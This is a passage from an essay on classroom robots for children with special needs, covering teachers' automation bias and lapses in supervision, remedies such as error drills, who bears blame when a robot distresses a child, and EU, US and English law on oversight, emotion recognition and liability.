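Sievers (2025), in *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom*, asked pupils about a lesson with a robot. They rated its competence highly, and 16 of 18 found it a useful addition. One said its explanations were sometimes easier to understand than the teacher's. A pupil who thinks this can still trust the teacher over the robot when the two disagree.

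In two studies of AI marking, by contrast, the software's mistakes gave teachers more to do as the authority on grades. The secondary-school students in *AI as a Teaching Partner* questioned the fairness of the AI's scores, especially when kind comments came with a low grade, and turned to their teachers to sort it out. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a teacher compared the software to "a kind of new TA" and still reviewed its first-pass feedback before deciding the grade.

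Unlike these students, a boy with a ten-word vocabulary can't read a mark, compare it with the comments and complain. If he is as slow to distrust a robot as the autistic children in Zhang's experiment, he may keep accepting its judgments unless an adult contradicts it in front of him. A teacher who does that regularly will probably keep her authority with the child.

The claim about managers rests mainly on plausibility. A robot can produce a chart for every child every week, and a headteacher with sixty pupils to report on may find "82 per cent correct" easier to use than "I think he's bored with it". Teachers have anticipated some of this. Ceha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which teachers feared that their role and a robot's would blur together, and were confused about who would be responsible for the robot. But a manager could equally distrust the chart, and a school that asks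 teachers to write a sentence beside each score makes managers less likely to favour the scores over teachers' judgement.

### When a better robot leaves more errors

Suppose a robot takes 120 actions in a session (all numbers in this example are assumed). The number of errors that reach the child is the number of actions, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong actions that the teacher fails to stop.

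| Robot's actions that are wrong | Errors in 120 actions | Errors the teacher stops | Errors that reach the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 90% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 30% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 90% | 0.12 |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | None | 0.6 |

With the less reliable robot, the teacher catches between five and six errors a session, so she expects them and stays alert. The more reliable robot makes only about one error a session, so she stops expecting errors and misses most of them. Over ten sessions, six of the less reliable robot's errors reach the child, compared with more than eight of the other's.

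This happens only if the teacher's attention falls faster than the robot improves. Here the improved robot makes a fifth as many errors, but the share she misses rises from 10 to 70 per cent. If she still stopped half of them, the child would be equally well off with either robot. Once the robot's error rate drops below 0.5 per cent, the child is better off than with the earlier one even if she misses every error.

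The example also assumes that the teacher stops 90 per cent of errors at the start, which is hard to believe when many of them are a one-second "Well done". If she stops only 70 per cent of the worse robot's errors, 1.8 reach the child, which is more than the better robot makes in total. Switching to a better robot is therefore most likely to increase the errors that reach the child where the teacher used to supervise well, as she might in a slow exercise with a preview of each action.

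Some evidence suggests that people try less hard when they work with better machines. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a mathematical model in which higher AI quality gives people less reason to pay attention, and tested it on 181 professional recruiters who each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters who had the better AI spent less time and effort on each application. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, is not convinced that they also made worse decisions. By his reading of the results, recruiters were right 74.4 per cent of the time with the better AI, 75.4 per cent with the worse one and 72.3 per cent with none, so accuracy was similar with either AI. He also doubts that the difference on another measure, which took the recruiters' confidence into account, would replicate.

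A teacher who supervises a robot could make the results worse, as the recruiters in Collins did. The better AI was right 85 per cent of the time by itself, but the recruiters lowered that accuracy by overruling it when it was right. If the teacher wrongly replaces just 1 per cent of the better robot's 118.8 correct actions, she adds about 1.2 errors while stopping 0.36, so the child would have done better without her supervision.

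A count of the robot's errors ignores how serious each one is. A mistimed hint wastes a few seconds, but if the robot carries on after a child has refused, it may make him unwilling to come back. With a very reliable robot, a teacher might sensibly ignore the hints and save her attention for refusals, distress and rejected words.

### Keeping the ability to correct

Schools could limit how long the robot runs at a time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people couldn't watch efficiently for rare failures over hours, and the 1993 experiment found a loss after about 20 minutes. The Dutch trial used its robot for 15 minutes at a time and the Utah clinic for about 10, but neither did so to protect the adults' attention or reported how many errors the adults missed. Short sessions are a reasonable precaution, but the evidence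 for them is only indirect. It is unclear whether a break fully restores attention, and the 20-minute laboratory result doesn't establish a safe limit for a classroom.

Rotating staff is less promising. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Rotation helps with the last of these. But a new adult may not know that a child's "ba" means ball, and in special education that knowledge matters more than alertness. It seems better to have a teacher and an assistant who both know the child swap places halfway through the lesson. Neither kind of rotation has yet been tested as a way to help people supervise a robot.

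*AI as Teammate* describes restoring displaced practice as the most straightforward remedy for deskilling in principle. For teachers, this means practising regularly without the robot. Research on skill decay suggests that skills last longer when people keep practising after first mastering them, but no trial has tested this remedy with teachers and robots. It would add little work, because the child needs sessions with a person anyway if skills learned with the robot are to generalise.

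Planned error drills have more research behind them. Early research on automation found that occasional mistakes kept users alert, and Borenstein and colleagues consider whether a robot should sometimes fail on purpose. They recognize that this would be dangerous for a child halfway up a ladder in an exoskeleton. A robot that deliberately rejects a child's correct words would do less harm, but the child would still suffer for the sake of the teacher's training. Teachers can practice without a child, either with a colleague playing the pupil or by watching recordings with false verdicts added and trying to stop each one in time.

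One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that discovering an invented reference "snapped me out of it", but such a jolt may not last. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when a machine was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts.

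Warnings and training may help teachers resist an AI's bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, though the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou, a researcher on the Greek study, says that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme for teachers on this basis but has no results yet.

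Changes to the screen may help less than designers hope. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people with a more transparent version of the aid followed its wrong advice about as often as people without it. Borenstein and colleagues suggest a robot that proceeds only when a caregiver gives permission, which would at least stop it from treating silence as approval. But some people in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted to approving an AI's commands without examining them, and a teacher who has already approved many requests can do the same.

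In Greece, teachers' marks were pulled towards a mark already on the page. The most direct way to prevent this with a robot is to have the teacher score each response before she sees the robot's score. Research on AI advice already distinguishes between showing people the advice from the start and asking them to decide first. The software could withhold its score for two seconds while the teacher taps "right" or "wrong", then use her score if the two differ. The child would still receive praise within the five seconds that discrete trials allow.

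Tapping on every trial would take some of the teacher's attention from the child, so she might do it for one block of ten trials in each session. If she and the robot disagreed on three of the ten, she could listen to those three recordings afterwards. This remedy, too, is untested with robots in special-needs classrooms. Testing it would be fairly cheap because teachers could score recorded sessions with known errors. Some would score before the robot gave its verdict and others after, and researchers would count how many of the robot's wrong verdicts each group corrected.

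## Who answers for what the robot does

If a teacher misses a robot's error, calling her responsible could mean that she caused the harm, that preventing it was her job, that she deserves blame, or that a court could make her pay. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated meanings like these in 1968 with the story of a drunken sea captain who was responsible for his ship's safety and then for its loss. A person can be responsible in one sense but not the others. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but may deserve no blame, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake that no manager could have prevented.

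### A fanfare in a quiet room

Suppose a robot in a special school is teaching an eight-year-old girl to name feelings. Overnight, the software supplier has replaced the soft chime for correct answers with a fanfare, without telling the school. The girl hates sudden noise, and this is in her plan. When the fanfare plays, she covers her ears. The software records that she hasn't answered, so the robot repeats its question. Her teacher presses Stop, but the robot finishes its sentence before stopping. The girl refuses to enter the room for the next three weeks.

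| Party | Part in causing the distress | What it owed the girl | Blame on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Started the session | To know her plan, watch her and stop the robot | Little or none, if she pressed Stop at once |
| School | Bought the robot and assigned the teacher | To train the teacher, and to find out how updates work | Some, if nobody had asked |
| Robot maker | Built a Stop button that waits for the end of a sentence | A button that works immediately | A good deal, since the problem was easy to foresee |
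| Software supplier | Changed the reward | To announce changes and let the school refuse them | Most of the blame for the fanfare |

The robot also helped to cause the distress, but it has no duties, and blaming it would achieve nothing. Small changes to the story would change how much blame each person deserves. If the fanfare had upset the girl the day before and the teacher had started the robot anyway, the teacher would deserve much more blame. If she had reported the problem and the headteacher had told her to carry on, most of that extra blame would be the headteacher's.

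### Blaming the nearest person

The case for excusing the teacher is short:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had a fair chance to prevent it.
2. The teacher had no warning of the fanfare, and her only control worked too late.

So she does not deserve blame for the girl's distress.

The first premise needs some care, because a person's fair chance to prevent harm may come well before the harm occurs. A driver who has fallen asleep can't steer, but could have stopped earlier to rest. The teacher's chance depends on whether she could see, judge and stop the robot's actions in time, and on whether she had reason that morning to refuse the session.

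People often blame the human operator anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Many public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and gave less attention to the automated system, which had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that height and then returned control to them in an emergency.

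Operators are sometimes at fault, though. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some blame, but it is much less clear that no one else did.

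A school rule can make a teacher answer for robot behavior she cannot control. *Regolamento Docenti IA*, the AI rules for lower-secondary teachers at Scuola Europa, a private school in Milan, gives the teacher final responsibility for all content produced or used in class. This is fair for a worksheet, which the teacher can read beforehand. But if the same rule were applied to a robot that composes its replies as it talks, the teacher would be responsible for remarks she first hears when the child does.

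### What a teacher accepts when she agrees to supervise

Professionals take on duties that other people don't have. A lifeguard can't excuse a drowning by saying that watching water is dull. On this view, a teacher who agrees to supervise a robot accepts the job's known difficulties, and missing an error is a failure to do the job. Similarly, England's code of practice on special educational needs holds teachers accountable for their pupils' progress even when an assistant or specialist is working with the child.

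This is a good reply to a teacher who was chatting to a colleague when the girl covered her ears. It is less convincing if the teacher didn't know what she was agreeing to, couldn't refuse, or wasn't given what she needed to do the job. A lifeguard who can't see the bottom of a cloudy pool should close it, but if the manager orders it to stay open, the manager deserves most of the blame for any harm that results. A newly qualified teacher who learns on Monday that a robot is coming on Tuesday has accepted little responsibility for what it does.

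Training is part of what teachers need to answer for what the robot does. For *Teaching With the Nao Robot*, Gardenghi and Gherardi (2024) interviewed teachers who had used NAO in three schools near Bologna during a European project from 2016 to 2018. They argue that teachers pass on their own assumptions and worries about technology to pupils, especially where a school doesn't guarantee training for everyone who will use the robot.

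Accepting a duty also doesn't mean accepting blame for every failure. If most trained people would miss the same error after watching a reliable machine for twenty minutes, the person who designed the job is more to blame than the person doing it.

Even a blameless teacher should comfort the girl and give her parents an honest account of what happened. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel worse about it than a bystander would, and would think less of him if he didn't. The teacher is in a similar position. An honest account is easier to give if the school doesn't treat it as an admission of fault.

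### Could it be nobody's fault?

Some philosophers worry that blame will fall on no one. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

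If a robot with a fixed script plays a fanfare, somebody at the software company chose it and can answer for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the robot uses a language model, because it may say something nobody chose, such as telling a grieving girl that her grandmother is watching over her.

But people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. A supplier can know that a talking robot will sometimes say something unsuitable about death, and that some autistic children will take it literally, without predicting the sentence about the grandmother. The supplier can test for such remarks, and the school can ask for the results. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no such gap, because we have several ways of holding people to account, even for machines that surprise us.

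Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, writing in the same year, thought the problem was real but was actually four problems: nobody to blame, nobody able to explain, nobody answerable to the public, and people who don't know what they are supposed to do to prevent harm. In a school, the last is probably the most common and the easiest to fix. In the fanfare case, the school, the robot maker and the software supplier each left something undone, perhaps because nobody had settled whose job it was.

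### A robot that must not notice sadness

Rungo (2026) reports in *Robot HONOR D1 e A1 incontrano i bambini* that the phone maker Honor took two humanoid robots to the Scuole Canossiane, a primary school in Monza, on 26 November 2026. Honor said that a robot can work alongside people but does not replace teachers or families. The smaller robot, Vita Boy, may one day assist teachers in class. It could tell a child that a sum is wrong, according to Zazoom's *Arriva a scuola il robot assistente che gira tra i banchi* (2026), but it must not work out whether the child is sad.

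The visit was a demonstration, and the robots still need certification before they go on sale. Vita Boy answered the children's questions, and Zazoom's *Monza il robot Vita Boy risponde alle domande degli alunni delle Canossiane* (2026) quotes it as telling them that it was the one who liked making friends. That claim is odd because the robot must not detect when a friend is unhappy.

Honor had little choice about the restriction in a school, though Italian coverage described it as a rule "chosen" for the robot. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In the version printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from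 biometric data. Such data can come from a person's face, voice or way of moving.

The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, so a robot may still register that a boy is sad if he says so in words and its software works only from the text. It may also detect a wave or a smile, provided it doesn't infer feelings from them. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give inferring students' interest and attention as an example of a banned use. The DREAM robot's software estimated how engaged and motivated each child was, so a school that bought a similar product today would probably need to rely on an exception.

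The rule makes the teacher responsible for noticing when a child is upset. If a boy is crying over his sums, Vita Boy might go on correcting them until an adult steps in. This division of work is sensible, given how badly software reads children's faces, but it assumes that an adult is watching the boy. Perhaps nobody is watching him in a class of 25, where the robot moves between desks so that the teacher can work with another group.

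### Europe's rules for robots that judge

Vita Boy would be allowed to check pupils' work, a task that may bring its own obligations. The AI Act treats certain uses as "high-risk", meaning they are legal but subject to strict requirements. In education, these include systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a pupil learns next. According to the Act's preamble, quoted by Zanichelli (2025), misuse in education can affect the course of a person's education and career. Rizzoli Education's *L'IA entra in classe* treats asking a chatbot for fantasy stories as low-risk, but puts using it to correct pupils' homework in a different category.

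A robot whose software scores a child's greetings and picks the next exercise looks high-risk under this definition. A supplier might claim the exemption for software that does only a narrow procedural task, but that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A system's "intended purpose" includes what the supplier claims in its sales material, so advertising can also affect how the system is classified. A robot that a therapist operates by hand, or one that plays a fixed script, probably isn't an AI system under the Act, since it doesn't infer from its input what to do. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so the robots in university studies may face lighter rules than the ones schools buy.

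For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the product so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A robot with only a Stop button would meet just part of this requirement. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its authority. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider.

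The deployer is normally the school. Scuola Europa, the same Milan school, accepts that role in its primary rules, the *Regolamento per insegnanti 2025/2026*, which also bar AI from replacing the teacher. Holding the school responsible is a better starting point than making the teacher answer for everything, because the Act places its duties on the organisations that choose and build the system. If a teacher lacks training or authority, that is evidence that the school hasn't met its own duties.

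None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for education and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products under EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, lists eleven changes, none of which rewrites the articles on oversight or deployers' duties. The ban on inferring emotions in schools remains in force. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support it, so a school might meet the new standard with one poor training session.

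It is also reasonable to doubt that legal oversight works. Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the oversight required. He argued that the policies also make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame to the human overseer. He proposed that institutions be required to show that oversight works before they rely on it. For a robot, the results of teachers' error drills could provide that evidence.

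### Lesson or treatment?

The ban on emotion recognition in education applies to a robot that reads a child's emotions at school, even if a therapist runs the session, unless the medical or safety exception covers it. The ban doesn't apply when the child uses the same robot in an independent clinic, although such systems will count as high-risk from December 2027.

Calling a session "therapy" is not enough to qualify for the exception. The Act's preamble mentions systems intended for therapeutic use, but the Commission's guidelines limit this to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Whether something is a medical device depends mainly on its manufacturer's intended purpose, which can include treating or alleviating a disability. A robot sold for teaching therefore doesn't become a medical device when a speech therapist uses it.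 A certified device would also fall outside the exception if a teacher used it to check which pupils were bored in maths. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could interpret the exception more broadly.

So a session that teaches greetings as part of a school plan is best treated as education, whoever delivers it. It could count as medical only if both the product and the session have a clinical purpose. A supplier that wants its robot to read children's feelings in a school would then have to present it as a treatment for autism or its effects, which relies on the view of autism that Richardson and colleagues criticised. Many schools may find it simpler to buy a robot without this feature.

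### When harm leads to compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects introduced by updates under their control. Courts must consider the needs of the people a product is meant for, which should matter for a robot sold for autistic children. If a case is too technical for a family to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective.

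The fanfare would probably still not lead to compensation. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and three weeks of refusing to enter a room may not qualify. English courts also expect a recognised psychiatric injury in most negligence claims for purely mental harm. The law rarely provides compensation for the most likely harms from a social robot, which are distress, lost trust and a wasted term.

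A claim against the school for poor supervision would fall under national law, because the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. In Italian state schools, the state takes the teacher's place in such claims and can recover the money from her only if she acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so a teacher who is partly to blame may owe nothing.

### American law on staff and therapy

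The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but its special education law regulates the adults who work with disabled children. Congress passed the law, now called the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, in 1975. Bateman recounts in *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child* that before then, schools excluded some disabled children entirely and taught many others very little.

Federal regulations require special-education teachers in public schools to hold state certification, and therapists to meet their state's professional standards. Teaching assistants may help if they are "appropriately trained and supervised". These rules apply to people, so a robot can't count as a qualified teacher or an assistant. If software chose every exercise while an untrained aide watched, the school would struggle to show that qualified staff were providing the child's specialist teaching.

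The robot might count as assistive technology, meaning an item that helps a disabled child function better. If the team that writes the child's plan decides that the child needs it, the school must provide it, along with any training the staff need. A teacher can then switch the robot off for the day, but before removing it permanently the school would normally have to give the parents written notice and revise the plan. Parents who think the teaching has failed can ask for a hearing, which may lead to extra lessons but not usually to damages.

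Some states have gone further on therapy. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. The law covers mental and behavioural health, so it probably wouldn't stop a robot from helping with speech exercises, but a behavioural programme for an autistic child could be a borderline case. A Nevada law passed the same year stops public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. A Nevada teacher could presumably still use a robot in a lesson about naming feelings, but it would be much harder to justify sending an upset pupil to talk to the robot instead of the counsellor.

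### English law on safeguarding

England has no general ban on emotion recognition in schools. The strictest duties there come from safeguarding, which means protecting children from abuse and other harm. Under the statutory guidance *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, every school must have a senior staff member as its designated safeguarding lead, and anyone who works there should report a concern about a child immediately.

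Suppose that while his teacher is helping another pupil, a boy tells a talking robot that someone hits him at home. A teaching assistant who heard this would have to report it, but the robot is not a member of staff, and nobody will act if the transcript sits unread on a company's server. The school is still responsible for protecting him, so it needs to know before the first session who will read the transcripts and how soon.

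The Department for Education published safety standards for generative AI products in schools in January 2025 and expanded them a year later. The topics include filtering, monitoring, privacy and testing. The expanded version also covers pupils' emotional development and mental health. It says developers should look for signs of distress and avoid products that pupils might treat as people. This standard is difficult for a social robot to meet, because its face, name and friendly voice are central to its design. The standards are guidance for suppliers and schools, not law, and they don't cover a robot that only plays a script.

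English case law limits how far a school can pass its duty to someone else. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl had suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty to her included seeing that the contractors took reasonable care. A court might apply the same reasoning if a supplier's software ran part of a lesson and the supplier was negligent, but would be less likely to if the supplier had only sold the school equipment.

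### Putting the division in writing

A written division of duties can settle in advance much of what the law leaves open. For the girl's school, it might look like this:

| Decision or task | Who has it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a session | The teacher, who may also refuse | The goal, the time limit and who will watch |
| Stopping it | Any adult present, and the child | How this child refuses, and how quickly the robot must stop |
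| Changing the robot's behaviour | The teacher, for rewards, pace and accepted answers | That the supplier sends no update until the school has tested it |
| Recording errors | The teacher, with a named colleague to review them | What the robot did, what the child did and who stepped in |
| Reading transcripts | The safeguarding lead or a trained deputy | How soon after each session |
| Telling parents | The teacher for minor distress, the headteacher for anything serious | The same day, including what the school doesn't yet know |
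| Withdrawing the robot | The teacher or parents for one child, the headteacher for everyone | Who may bring it back, and after what checks |

Each line of the document should name someone who has the means to do the job. Otherwise, the document only records in advance whom the school will blame. If the teacher has to record errors, the timetable should include five minutes after the session to write them down. If she has to stop the robot, someone should measure how quickly the Stop button stops it before a child uses the robot.

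The teacher's notes should be separate from the robot's log. In the fanfare case, the log would show a correct answer, a reward and a missing answer, but not that the child was frightened. The colleague who reviews the notes should also see near misses, such as a false verdict that the teacher overrode in time, because these may be the only warning the school gets. Teachers will soon stop reporting near misses if each report counts against them.

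The supplier contract has to match the document, or a promise to test updates means little. It should also settle what happens to the recordings and lessons if the company closes, as Moxie's maker did.

Withdrawing the robot should be easier than bringing it back. A teacher who sees that a robot frightens a child shouldn't need a meeting before putting it away, and parents shouldn't have to prove a defect. In the United States, the school may then have to revise the child's plan. Someone other than the person who bought the robot should have to agree before it returns, since a headteacher who has spent $10,000 on it has a reason to think the problem is solved. The girl should have a say too. If she still covers her ears when she sees the robot, the supplier's assurance that the chime is back isn't enough reason to bring it back.
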